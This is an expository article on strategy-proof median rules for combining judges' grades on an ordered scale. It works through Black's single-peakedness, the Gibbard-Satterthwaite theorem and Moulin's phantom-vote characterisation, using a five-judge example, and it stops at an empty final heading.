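# Strategy-Proof Median Rules for Combining Grades on an Ordered Scale

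## Grades, peaks and what a strategy-proof rule is

Median rules combine the grades of several judges into one final grade by taking the grade in the middle, or in some other fixed place, when the grades are ordered from best to worst. They are a topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many opinions into one decision. Most panels that grade wines, pianists or figure skaters average the grades instead, sometimes after dropping the highest and lowest. Under averaging, a judge who wants a higher result can usually get one by giving a higher grade than he believes in. Under the median he has no reason to do so, provided that he has one preferred result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction.

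### Five judges and one candidate

Suppose a panel of five judges must give a candidate, such as a wine, a pianist or a job applicant, one grade from the list Reject, Poor, Acceptable, Good, Very good, Excellent. Judge 1 thinks the right grade is Poor, judge 2 Acceptable and judge 3 Good, while judges 4 and 5 both think it is Very good.

The list is a *grade scale*, a set of grades ordered from worst to best, with no assumption about the distances between them. The scale doesn't specify, for example, whether the step from Good to Very good is as large as the step from Poor to Acceptable. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, call such a scale a "common language" and note that even numerical grades may be unevenly spaced. An extra point often represents more near the top of a scale than in the middle, so going from 98 to 99 out of 100 might be worth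 five times as much as going from 75 to 76. The Danish school marks of the time ran 0, 3, 5, 6 and so on up to 11, then 13, in an attempt to even out the steps.

An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns the judges' reported grades into one final grade. A judge may report a grade that he does not think right, and the rule uses only the reported grades. Balinski and Laraki reserve the term *aggregation function* for rules that meet three conditions. The rule must be *anonymous*, meaning that the result does not depend on which judge gave which grade, so a rule that counts the chair's grade twice does not qualify. It must be *unanimous*, meaning that if all the judges report the same grade, that is the final grade. A rule that always returns Good is anonymous but not unanimous. Finally, the rule must be *monotonic*, meaning that the final grade cannot fall if one judge raises his grade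 and must rise if all of them do.

An *order function* returns the kth highest reported grade, for a fixed k. The five grades in the example, from highest to lowest, are Very good, Very good, Good, Acceptable and Poor, so k = 2 gives Very good and k = 4 gives Acceptable. The *median rule* is the order function that returns the middle grade. Here that is the third, so the panel's result is Good. Finding the median only requires sorting the grades, so it works on a scale that has no distances between grades.

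With an even number of judges, there are two middle grades. If judge 5 falls ill, the other four grades are Very good, Good, Acceptable and Poor, and the median rule returns the lower of the middle two, Acceptable. It doesn't average them because nothing on a grade scale lies halfway between Acceptable and Good. The statistician Francis Galton, who argued for the "middlemost estimate" in 1907, would have averaged them.

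### What a judge wants

A judge's *peak* is the final grade he likes best. His preference is *single-peaked* if he likes the final grade less the further it moves from his peak in either direction. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) define single-peakedness to mean that whenever a grade y lies between the peak x and a third grade z, the judge prefers x to y and y to z.

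Judge 3, whose peak is Good, therefore prefers Good to Very good and Very good to Excellent. He also prefers Good to Acceptable, Acceptable to Poor, and Poor to Reject. Single-peaked preferences can rank grades on opposite sides of the peak in either order. Judge 3 may prefer Excellent to Acceptable because he dislikes seeing candidates underrated, or he may prefer Acceptable to Excellent.

Single-peakedness is still a strong condition. Of the 720 ways to rank six grades without ties, only 32 are single-peaked, and 10 of those have their peak at Good. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose preferences are not single-peaked because he likes an income tax rate of 20% best, 70% next and 40% third. Similarly, a judge on a grading panel might want Good but prefer Reject to Acceptable, perhaps because he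 would rather see the candidate reapply next year than barely pass now.

A judge's peak is the final grade he most wants the candidate to receive, which may differ from the grade he thinks the candidate deserves. For a conscientious judge, the two are the same. A judge who wants a compatriot to do well has his peak at Excellent, however badly the compatriot skated. His preference is still single-peaked, because he likes each grade less the further it falls below Excellent. If a rule gives him no reason to hide his peak, he will report Excellent. In the literature, an "honest" report is one that matches the judge's peak, even if it differs from his opinion of the candidate's merit.

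Judges may also care about things other than the final grade. Balinski and Laraki suggest that a judge might want to grade honestly for its own sake, want the other judges to be honest, or want to agree with his colleagues or differ from them. In their view nobody knows the judges' real preferences, which change from one competition to the next. Single-peakedness over the final grade is therefore a simplification, though they think it reasonable for most judges who grade.

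### One candidate's grade, or a line of candidates

Single-peaked preferences are better known from the theory of elections, and that use is easy to confuse with their use in grading. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with first discussing them, in 1948. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) recounts that Black had in mind both quantities, such as how much of a public good to provide, and political candidates arranged from left to right.

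In an election, one left-to-right order of the candidates has to fit every voter, and each voter has to like candidates less the further they stand from his favourite in either direction. This can easily fail. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. As Elkind and colleagues note, only the two candidates at the ends of the order can be anybody's last choice. Here all three are somebody's last choice, so no order fits. Majority voting also breaks down, because two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a pattern social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

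Now let the same three people grade the candidates, each giving Very good to his favourite, Good to his second choice and Acceptable to his third. Candidate A receives Very good, Acceptable and Good. The preferences that count are those over A's final grade, and if each grade is also the result its author would like A to get, the three peaks lie at Very good, Acceptable and Good. All three preferences can be single-peaked, and the same goes for B and for C. The only line involved is the grade scale, which the organisers fixed before anyone voted. Strategy-proof grading needs single-peakedness along that line, for one candidate at a time, and needs no assumption about how the candidates relate to one another. (A judge who cares about A's grade only because he wants A to finish above B has a different sort of wish, one about rankings.)

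### How exaggeration pays under the mean

To take a mean, the panel must first put numbers on the grades, which assumes distances between grades that the scale doesn't define. If the panel codes the grades from 0 for Reject to 5 for Excellent, the five honest grades become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Their mean is 2.8, a little short of Good.

Judge 5, whose peak is 4, finds this too low. If he reports 5 instead of 4, the total becomes 15 and the mean 3.0, which is closer to his peak, so he gains by misreporting by one step. Judge 4 could do the same, and if both did, the mean would reach 3.2.

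Every judge in this example has such a move. Each row below changes one judge's report to the one that suits him best and keeps the other four reports honest.

| Judge | Peak | Best report | Mean if he sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor (1) | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | Acceptable (2) | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Good (3) | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Very good (4) | 5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | Very good (4) | 5 | 3.0 |

Judge 3 does best, since he gets exactly his peak. If all five judges misreport at once, the grades they give are 0, 0, 4, 5 and 5, and the mean happens to be 2.8 again.

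When a panel of n judges combines grades by the mean, a judge with peak p does best to report np − S, where S is the total of the other judges' reports, because that makes the mean exactly p. If np − S falls off the scale, his best report is the nearest end. In the table, judge 3's best report is 5 × 3 − 11 = 4. For judge 5 the formula gives 5 × 4 − 10 = 10, so his best report is 5. If the other four had all reported 5, S would be 20 and judge 5's best report would be 0, although his peak is the same. His best report therefore depends on the others' reports, which he normally has to guess. Only a judge whose peak is at one end of the scale can report it without considering the other reports.

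Balinski and Laraki measure this exposure by taking the worst possible set of grades and adding the number of judges who could raise the final grade to the number who could lower it. With five judges, any order function scores 6, while the mean scores the maximum of 10 because every judge can move it either way.

A common remedy is the *trimmed mean*, the average of the scores left after dropping one or more of the highest and lowest. It helps, but a judge can still gain by misreporting. With one score dropped at each end, the honest grades leave 2, 3 and 4, and the result is 3.0. If judge 2, whose peak is 2, reports 0, the rule drops his 0 but keeps judge 1's grade of 1, and the result falls to about 2.67, closer to judge 2's peak. Whether real voters look for such moves is a question for experiments.

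### What strategy-proof means

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no judge can ever get a final grade he prefers by reporting something other than his peak. Weymark defines this through its opposite, calling a rule manipulable if some judge, with some set of preferences, can get a result he likes better by reporting falsely than by reporting honestly. One instance is therefore enough to disqualify a rule, and judge 5's move from 2.8 to 3.0 disqualifies the mean. Under a strategy-proof rule, a judge's honest report must be at least as good for him as any other, whatever the remaining judges report, truthfully or not. He therefore doesn't need to guess what they will do, and Jennings and colleagues point out that sincerity remains his best course even if his beliefs about them are wrong or contradictory.

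For single-peaked preferences, strategy-proofness is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check. Compared with reporting his peak honestly, any other report by a judge must either leave the final grade unchanged or move it further from his peak on the same side. This condition is necessary. If a judge's peak is below the final grade and a false report would lower that grade, some single-peaked preference with the same peak ranks the new grade above the old one, even if the new grade is well below the peak. Single-peakedness does not restrict comparisons between grades on opposite sides of the peak. A judge with that preference would gain by lying, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Balinski and Laraki use essentially the same condition under the name strategy-proof-in-grading. The median rule satisfies it.

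Strategy-proofness alone is easy to achieve. The rule that always returns Good is strategy-proof because no report changes the result. The rule that returns whatever judge 1 reports is also strategy-proof, because he gets his peak by telling the truth and the other judges cannot affect the result. Neither is a sensible way to run a panel, so the question is whether a rule can be strategy-proof and also have other desirable properties.

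### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and the way round it

If there are three or more possible outcomes, chance plays no part in the choice, and each person may rank the outcomes in any order, then the only strategy-proof rules that can reach every outcome are dictatorships, in which the result is always one particular person's favourite. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Satterthwaite's *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975). It would apply to the example panel, whose scale has six grades, if the judges could hold any of the 720 possible rankings of those grades. Asking for grades instead of rankings would not help, because Gibbard showed that, whatever the form of ballot, only trivial procedures can guarantee each participant a best strategy for any preferences they might have.

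Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions avoids its conclusion. A scale with two grades, Pass and Fail, has too few outcomes for the theorem to apply, and a simple majority vote on it is strategy-proof. For longer scales, the median comes from restricting preferences. If the 688 rankings of the six grades that are not single-peaked are excluded, there are anonymous, strategy-proof rules that can produce every grade on the scale. The median is one, and Moulin showed in 1980 that it belongs to a large class of them.

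The restriction applies only to judges' preferences, so each of the five may still report any grade from Reject to Excellent, for any reason. The guarantee does not cover a judge whose preference is not among the 32.

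## Why the median gives a judge no reason to misreport

The median of an odd number of grades is the highest grade that a majority of judges report or exceed. In the panel of five, judges 3, 4 and 5 report Good or better, but only judges 4 and 5 report Very good or better, so the median is Good. It can rise to Very good only if a third judge reports Very good or better, and fall to Acceptable only if the number reporting Good or better drops from three to two. To prove the median is strategy-proof, it is enough to check which judges can cause either change and whether they would want to.

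### The proof by cases

Take any judge and any reports from the others, honest or not, and let M be the median when he reports his peak.

Suppose a judge's peak is below M, the median when he reports truthfully. His grade doesn't count toward the support for M, so lowering it leaves the result at M. Raising it may add support to a grade above M and lift the result. He can therefore only produce M or a higher grade. These all lie on the same side of his peak and M is the nearest, so he likes M best among them if his preference is single-peaked. This is the only step in the proof that uses single-peakedness. The rest relies only on counting grades, so it holds whatever the judges prefer.

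The same reasoning applies in reverse to a judge whose peak is above M. Fewer than a majority of the grades exceed M, and his is already one of them, so raising it doesn't increase their number and the result stays at M. Lowering it either leaves the result at M or moves it down, away from his peak.

A judge whose peak is M already has the result he likes best.

The table applies the proof to the five judges, changing one judge's report at a time while the other four report honestly. One judge can move the median only between the two middle grades of the other four. If he reports honestly, the median is his own grade when it falls between those two, and otherwise it is the nearer of them.

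| Judge | Peak | Other four grades | Results he can bring about | Reports that give Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Acceptable, Good, Very good, Very good | Good, Very good | Reject to Good |
| 2 | Acceptable | Poor, Good, Very good, Very good | Good, Very good | Reject to Good |
| 3 | Good | Poor, Acceptable, Very good, Very good | Acceptable, Good, Very good | Good only |
| 4 | Very good | Poor, Acceptable, Good, Very good | Acceptable, Good | Good to Excellent |
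| 5 | Very good | Poor, Acceptable, Good, Very good | Acceptable, Good | Good to Excellent |

Judge 1 would like a lower result, but reporting Reject instead of Poor changes nothing. He can raise the result to Very good by reporting Very good himself, but he would be worse off, because anyone with single-peaked preferences and a peak at Poor prefers Good to Very good. Judge 4 can report Excellent, which helped him under the mean, but the result stays Good because there are still only two reports at Very good or above. Only Judge 3 can move the result in both directions, and he has no reason to because Good is his peak.

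The same proof works for every order function if "at least k judges" replaces "a majority". Elkind and colleagues make this point about the rule that always returns the lowest peak.

### Groups of judges

Judges 4 and 5 could raise the mean to 3.2 by both reporting Excellent, but they can't raise the median. That would take three reports of Very good or above, and they already supply two. The third would have to come from judge 1, 2 or 3, each of whom prefers Good to Very good.

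A group of judges cannot change the median by misreporting together without making at least one of its own members worse off. Suppose honest reports give the result M, and the group raises it by misreporting. Fewer than a majority of the honest grades exceeded M, but a majority of the new grades do, so at least one member whose peak is M or lower must have reported a grade above M. The new result is further above his peak than M was, so he is worse off. If the group lowers the result instead, some member whose peak is M or higher must have reported a grade below M, and he is worse off for the same reason. Social choice theorists call a rule with this property *group strategy-proof*.

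Elkind and colleagues give a shorter proof for a single voter that extends to groups. It relies on a result due to Black: with an odd number of judges and single-peaked preferences, a majority prefers the median grade to any other grade. Suppose the median is Good and every member of a group would prefer another grade, say Very good. Then none of them belongs to the majority that prefers Good to Very good. That majority remains whatever the group reports, so Very good cannot win every majority comparison, as the median must.

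Neither proof rules out bribery. Judge 4 could pay judge 3 to report Very good, or promise him a favour on another candidate, and either might be worth more to judge 3 than the loss of a grade. He would then care about something besides this candidate's final grade.

### An even number of judges

Suppose four judges have their peaks at Poor, Acceptable, Very good and Excellent, or 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the earlier coding. The two middle grades are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. If the judge at 4 reports 5, the middle grades become 2 and 5 and the result rises to 3.5, closer to his peak. Similarly, the judge at 2 can lower the result to 2.5 by reporting 1. Averaging the two middle grades, which most textbooks call the median, is therefore not strategy-proof. With four judges, it is the same as the trimmed mean that drops one score at each end.

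Sometimes judges can exploit the average only as a group. If their peaks are 2, 2, 4 and 4, no judge gains by misreporting alone, but the two judges with peaks at 4 can both report 5 and raise the average from 3 to 3.5.

Taking the lower of the two middle grades restores the guarantee. The result is the highest grade that a majority of the judges, here three of the four, reach or exceed, so the proof by cases applies unchanged. With peaks at 1, 2, 4 and 5, the rule gives 2, and it still gives 2 if the judge whose peak is 4 reports 5. Always taking the upper middle grade also works, with "at least half" replacing "a majority" in the proof.

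The organisers have to settle which of the two middle grades to take before they see the grades. Suppose they instead took whichever was nearer to the mean of all four grades, and the lower one in a tie. Peaks of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3, so the tie gives a result of 2. If one of the judges at 4 reports 5, the mean becomes 3.25, the upper middle grade is now nearer, and he gets the 4 he wanted.

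For the panel at 1, 2, 4 and 5, the lower rule returns Acceptable and the upper rule returns Very good. Majority comparisons don't decide between the two. Elkind and colleagues point out that with an even number of voters, no alternative from one middle peak to the other loses to any other. In this panel those alternatives are Acceptable, Good and Very good. The organisers could also make the number of votes odd by adding a fixed grade of their own, called a phantom vote.

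Another method is to let one person break ties. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, describes a 1961 majority game in which one voter, like a committee's president, decides whenever the votes are equal. For a panel with an even number of judges, this amounts to counting the chair's grade twice and taking the median. If the judge at 4 is the chair, the grades are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, and the result is 4. The rule is not anonymous, but it is strategy-proof. The chair is in the same position as two judges who share a peak and always report the same grade, and the result on groups shows that such a pair can't gain by misreporting.

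### From Black to Moulin

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black published a theorem about committees that vote on motions. As Vlek states it in *Duncan Black*, the committee will adopt the median motion if all the voters have single-peaked preferences. The theorem concerns which motion wins when the members vote in line with their preferences.

Salles took the 1961 game from *Stability in Voting*, a paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson. They said in passing that any voting procedure was unlikely to ensure that insincere voting never helps a voter. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved a version of this conjecture more than a decade later.

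Dummett and Farquharson also relaxed Black's condition. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Single-peakedness along a given line permits 8 of these, and their condition permits 10. The two extra rankings put an option at one end of the line first and tie the other two. For example, a judge might have his peak at Poor and be indifferent between Good and Very good. The median still gives him no reason to misreport, since he can't bring about anything he prefers. But the result on groups weakens, because he can report Very good to help judges 4 and 5 without losing anything himself.

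In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin found a family of strategy-proof rules by studying the case where each person reports only a peak, as a judge on a panel does.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Under the median, reporting one's peak is a *weakly dominant* strategy, which means that it never gives a judge a worse result than another report would, and that each false report gives a worse result for some combination of the others' grades. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, note that no other report has this property. For instance, if judge 3's peak is Good but he reports Very good, he moves the median from Good to Very good whenever two of the other judges report Good or below and two report Very good or above.

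In many other situations, a false report doesn't change the result. The last column of the table shows that judge 1 gets the same result from four of the six possible reports, and judge 4 from three. If the other four judges all report the same grade, the fifth judge's report has no effect.

A strategy-proof rule can still allow very bad outcomes. Suppose all five judges think a candidate is Excellent but all five report Reject, so the median is Reject. If one judge switches to Excellent, four reports of Reject remain and the median does not change. No judge can do better by changing only his own report, so the five reports form a Nash equilibrium, although every judge would prefer any other result. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) use a similar example to make this point in *Secure implementation*.

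They propose a stricter requirement: honesty must be a dominant strategy, and every Nash equilibrium must give the result that honest reports would have given. They then prove that, for single-peaked preferences on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the only rules that return a single result and meet this requirement are those in which one person always gets his favourite among the results the rule can produce.

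The beginning of Saijo and colleagues' proof shows why the requirement is so severe. Suppose a strategy-proof rule can produce more than one result, and everybody reports the lowest possible result while wanting the highest. If nobody could change the outcome alone, these reports would be a bad equilibrium. So someone must be able to raise the result alone when everyone else reports the lowest. Repeating the argument from other starting points shows that the same person gets his way every time. Replacing the median with another non-dictatorial rule from Moulin's family therefore would not remove the problem on such a scale.

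The mean does better in this respect. Puppe and Rollmann cite a result by Renault and Trannoy that, with one quantity to decide and voters whose peaks all differ, the mean has exactly one equilibrium. Voters whose peaks are above the outcome report the top of the scale, those whose peaks are below it report the bottom, and at most one voter reports anything in between. Two judges in the example share a peak, but the equilibrium is still unique. Judges 1 and 2 report 0, judges 3, 4 and 5 report 5, and the mean is 3, or Good. That is also the median of their honest grades, though the reports that produce it show little of what the judges think.

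The median's bad equilibria matter less if a real panel is unlikely to end up in one. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, argue that these equilibria are not plausible. They count an equilibrium as plausible only if it is the limit of behaviour in which people make mistakes but choose reports with higher expected payoffs more often. Since an honest report is never worse than any other, each judge in a plausible equilibrium must report honestly at least as often as if he picked grades at random, which is at least one time in six on a six-grade scale.

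The equilibrium at Reject breaks up if four of the five judges each independently report Excellent one time in six and Reject otherwise. About 12% of the time, two of them report Excellent and two report Reject, so the fifth judge's grade decides the result. Reporting Reject is then strictly worse for him on average than reporting Excellent, so he would stop doing it.

Velez and Brown prove that honest reporting gives the right result in every plausible equilibrium, whatever shared beliefs the participants start from, exactly when the rule is strategy-proof and *non-bossy*. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change the result without making himself better or worse off. The median meets both conditions because a judge who moves the result by misreporting always moves it away from his peak. The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is not non-bossy,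 because a losing bidder can lower the winner's price without affecting himself. Some of the auction's bad equilibria are plausible by Velez and Brown's standard.

Their answer is good for judges who sometimes try an honest grade and would notice if it made a difference. It is less reassuring for a panel with a settled custom, such as giving every candidate Very good. A judge who breaks the custom alone will see no effect and may conclude that there is no point.

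A judge also has to recognise that honesty is his best course, and with the median this takes some thought. The economist Shengwu Li calls a procedure *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a participant first departs from honesty, the best result he could get by departing is no better for him than the worst he could get by staying honest. The median fails this test on a sealed ballot. If judge 3 honestly reports Good, the result could be Reject, and if he exaggerates and reports Very good, the result could be Good. To see that honesty is still best, he has to compare the two reports separately for each possible set of grades from the other judges.

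*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that no procedure for questioning the judges in stages makes the median obviously strategy-proof. Among rules that respect unanimity, only combinations of the lowest peak, the highest peak and dictatorship can be made obviously strategy-proof. For the lowest peak, the chair can start at Reject, ask whether anyone wants to stop there, and move up one grade at a time until someone does. A judge can safely pass on any grade below his peak, because any later stop up to his peak will be closer to what he wants. With the five judges of the example, judge 1 would stop the procedure at Poor.

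## The full family of strategy-proof rules

The proof that the median is strategy-proof holds whatever the other judges report, so it also applies when the organisers add a fixed vote of their own. For example, the four judges have peaks at 1, 2, 4 and 5 on the scale from 0 (Reject) to 5 (Excellent). If the organisers add a fixed vote of 3, the median of the five votes is 3, and no judge can gain by misreporting.

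A *phantom vote* is a fixed grade added to the judges' reports before taking the median. Organisers can add several, at any grades, as long as they choose them before seeing the reports and the total number of votes is odd. In 1980 Moulin proved that every strategy-proof rule that treats the judges alike and uses only their peaks is a median with phantom votes.

### Moulin's theorem

Suppose a panel has n judges. A rule is *tops-only* if the result depends only on the judges' peaks. By Moulin's theorem, an anonymous tops-only rule is strategy-proof exactly when there are n + 1 phantom votes, α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ, such that

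result = median of (r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, α₁, …, αₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the judges' reports. The formula takes the median of 2n + 1 votes, so there is always a single middle one. A rule of this form is a *generalized median*. Moulin worked with the whole real line, and Weymark shows that the theorem holds for any set of at least two numbers, which covers a scale of six grades.

Two of the phantoms drop out if the rule must also be *efficient*, meaning that it never returns a grade when another would suit some judge better and no judge worse. With single-peaked preferences, the result must then lie between the lowest and highest peaks. When every judge reports 0, the median of all the votes is the smallest phantom, so that phantom must be at 0. Similarly, when every judge reports 5, the median is the largest phantom, which must be at 5. These two phantoms cancel out in the median, leaving n − 1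 that matter. Conversely, any rule with n − 1 phantoms is efficient, because the n reports are a majority of the 2n − 1 votes and the median can't fall outside their range.

A panel of three therefore has two phantoms to place. Suppose the judges report 1, 2 and 5.

| Phantoms | The five votes in order | Result | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0, 1, 2, 5, 5 | 2 | The median report |
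| 5 and 5 | 1, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | The highest report |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 1 | The lowest report |
| 3 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | Good, unless all the judges are on one side of it |

The last rule can return a grade that nobody reported. With reports of 4, 5 and 5 it gives 4, the lowest of the three, so the result moves away from Good only as far as all the panel's members agree. That might suit organisers who have a standard grade and want to depart from it only by consensus.

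Every order function belongs to the family. To get the kth highest of n reports, the organisers put n − k phantoms at the top of the scale and k − 1 at the bottom. For example, the lower middle grade of four judges needs one phantom at 5 and two at 0. Most rules in the family are not order functions. With six grades, there are 21 different pairs of phantoms for three judges and 126 sets of four for five judges, and only five of those 126 sets produce order functions.

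### Why there are no others

The harder half of the theorem is showing that no rule outside this family is strategy-proof. The proof starts from the condition given earlier, that under a strategy-proof rule, a judge whose true grade is above or below the result can't move the result closer to that grade by submitting a different one.

Let M be the result, and take a judge whose report is below M. None of his other reports can bring the result below M. Suppose he changes his report to 0. If the result rose above M, a judge whose peak is 0 could gain by sending the original report, which would bring the result back down to M. So the result stays at M. Similarly, a judge whose report is above M can change it to 5 without changing the result. Jennings and colleagues derive all their descriptions of the family from replacing reports with 0 or 5 in this way.

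Suppose first that M is not any judge's report. If we change the reports below M to 0 and those above M to 5, one at a time, the result is still M. Every report is now 0 or 5, so if the rule is anonymous, the result depends only on how many are 5. Let αₖ be the result when k reports are 5 and the rest are 0. Then M = αₖ, where k is the number of reports that were originally above M. The n + 1 values α₀ to αₙ are the phantoms. They never fall as k grows, because if changing a report from 0 to 5 could lower the result, a judge whose peak is 0 would gain by reporting 5.

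Suppose e judges reported exactly M and a judges reported higher grades. Changing the higher reports to 5 and the lower ones to 0 again leaves the result at M. If the e reports of M are also changed to 0, the result cannot rise. It becomes αₐ, so αₐ is at most M. If they are changed to 5 instead, the result cannot fall. It becomes αₐ₊ₑ, so αₐ₊ₑ is at least M.

It remains to check that M is the median of the 2n + 1 votes, meaning that at least n + 1 of them are at M or above and at least n + 1 are at M or below. The votes at M or above include a + e reports and the n − a − e + 1 phantoms from αₐ₊ₑ to αₙ, for a total of n + 1. The votes at M or below include n − a reports and the a + 1 phantoms from α₀ to αₐ, also n + 1 in total. If nobody reported M, the same count holds with e = 0.

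For instance, if three judges report 1, 2 and 5 and both phantoms are at 3, the median is 3. If the judges instead report the ends of the scale, 0, 0 and 5, the median with the same phantoms is still 3.

A strategy-proof rule is completely determined by its results when every judge gives either the lowest or the highest grade. Elkind and colleagues credit Thomson with reading the theorem as a method for constructing such rules. The organisers choose any result for each of these "extremist" profiles, provided that the result never falls as more judges move to the top grade, and exactly one strategy-proof rule agrees with their choices. For a panel of three, they have to choose only two grades, one for a profile of one Excellent and two Rejects, and one for two Excellents and one Reject. Choosing Reject for the first and Excellent for the second gives the median.

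The phantoms also measure how much power a group of judges has, as Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) explain in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*. Any k judges can guarantee a result of at least αₖ by all reporting 5, and any n − k judges can guarantee a result of at most αₖ by all reporting 0. With both phantoms at 3, one judge out of three can stop the result from falling below Good, or from rising above it. Under the ordinary median, either takes two judges.

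Two properties of the median extend to the whole family. Moulin showed that all these rules are group strategy-proof. Also, when one judge changes his report, the result can move only within the range between his old report and his new one. If he switches from Good to Very good, the result either stays the same or also moves from Good to Very good.

### Rules that use more than the peaks

A judge on a grading panel hands in one grade, so the organisers learn only his reported peak. They could instead ask for his whole ranking of the possible results, and some strategy-proof rules would use it. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give an example in which the group chooses only between the two ends of the scale, by majority vote. On the six grades, this is a vote between Reject and Excellent. The rule is anonymous, and nobody gains by voting against his own preference between two options. But two judges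 with their peaks at Good may prefer different ends of the scale, so the judges' peaks do not determine the result.

This rule differs from the others in having a gap between its possible results. Weymark proves that a strategy-proof rule is tops-only exactly when its possible results form an interval, with no grade missing between two possible ones. Suppose a strategy-proof rule can return Acceptable and Very good but not Good, and every judge's peak is Good. If they all prefer Acceptable to Very good, the result must be Acceptable, because a strategy-proof rule has to return the possible result that everybody likes best. If they all prefer Very good to Acceptable, the result must be Very good. The peaks are the same in both cases but the results differ, so the rule is not tops-only. An efficient rule can return every grade, so a strategy-proof rule that is efficient is always tops-only.

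On a continuous scale, continuity can replace the tops-only condition. Continuity means that a small change in one person's preference makes only a small change in the result. *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"* (Ching 1998) considers a group choosing the level of a public good and shows that a rule is strategy-proof and continuous exactly when it is an "augmented median-voter solution", a form of Moulin's rules that also allows unequal treatment. The vote between the two ends is not continuous, because a slight change in the preference of someone almost indifferent between them can move the result from one end to the other. On a scale of six grades, the smallest possible change in the result is a whole grade, so the condition on gaps is the useful one there.

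The family also depends on which preferences judges may have. Massó and Moreno de Barreda study people who always prefer the result nearer to their peak. This excludes many single-peaked preferences, so rules that only people with those preferences could exploit become strategy-proof. Suppose a single judge grades on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule returns 1/4 if he reports 1/2 or less and 3/4 if he reports more. A judge who prefers the nearer of the two results gets it by reporting his peak honestly. A judge with his peak at 3/8 who prefers 3/4 to 1/4 would instead report 7/8.

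Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that when people care only about how far the result is from their preferred one, the strategy-proof rules are Moulin's rules and versions of them that skip parts of the scale. These versions switch from one side of each gap to the other at its midpoint. They are useful when some results are not available, as when a town can build a facility only at certain places along a road. A grading panel can't use them without first deciding how far apart its grades are.

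### Judges with unequal power

Some panels want to give certain judges more weight. Moulin's second theorem covers rules that are tops-only and strategy-proof but not anonymous. Each group S of judges, including the empty group, has its own fixed grade β(S), which is the highest grade that the group can secure by itself. A larger group can always secure at least as much as any smaller group within it. The rule is then

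result = the maximum, over all groups S, of min(β(S), the lowest report in S).

Each group can secure a grade equal to its own limit or the lowest grade that any of its members wants, whichever is lower. The result is the highest grade that any group secures.

Suppose a panel has a chair and two ordinary judges, A and B. The organisers decide that the chair alone can lift the result as far as Good, A and B together as far as Very good, and the chair with either of them as far as Excellent. An ordinary judge alone can't lift it at all. Let A report 1, B report 2 and the chair report 5.

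| Group | Limit β(S) | Lowest report in the group | Grade the group secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | none | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chair | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A and chair | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B and chair | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The highest grade in the last column is 3, so the result is Good. If A and the chair swap their reports, the highest grade any group can secure is 2, which A and B secure together. The result then falls to Acceptable, even though the same three grades were reported.

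A rule for n judges has a limit β(S) for each of the 2ⁿ groups S, so a panel of five has 32 limits. If the rule is anonymous, β(S) depends only on the size of S, which leaves six limits, and the limit for groups of k judges is the phantom αₖ. At the other extreme, if one judge is a dictator, every group that includes him has the limit 5 and every other group has the limit 0. A panel of four whose chair counts twice lies in between. The chair and any one colleague can secure Excellent, and so can the three others together, but the chair alone or any two of the others can secure nothing above Reject.

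Weymark uses the mirror image of the formula, a minimum of maxima, which describes the same rules. Moulin proved his two theorems separately. Weymark derives the phantom votes from the formula for groups, and Jennings and colleagues connect the two theorems by showing that unequal judges also need phantoms, but ones that depend on the order of the judges' reports. The organisers rank the judges from the highest report to the lowest, and the kth phantom is the limit of the group formed by the first k judges. In the example the chair comes first, then B, then A, so the phantoms are 0, 3, 5 and 5. The median of these and the reports 1, 2 and 5 is 3, as before. This method saves a lot of work on large panels. With 20 judges, the formula for groups covers more than a million groups, while the median needs 21 phantoms.

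In 1993 Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti described these rules as a series of yes-or-no votes. For each grade above the lowest, the panel votes on whether the result should be at least that grade, and a judge counts as voting yes if his report reaches it. Each vote has a list of *winning coalitions*, the groups whose yes votes are enough for the grade to pass. The result is the highest grade that passes. Any group that can pass "Very good or better" must also be able to pass "Good or better", since otherwise a higher grade could pass while a lower one failed.

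A group wins the vote on a grade, and so goes on that grade's list, exactly when its limit is at least that grade. In the example, the chair alone can win the vote on "Good or better", as can A and B together. Any two judges can win the vote on "Very good or better", but "Excellent" requires the chair and at least one other judge. When only the chair reports above Acceptable, the vote on Good passes, the vote on Very good fails, and the result is Good. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved their theorem for finite scales and for rules that can return every grade, and Jennings and colleagues show that it holds without either restriction.

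### One curve for panels of every size

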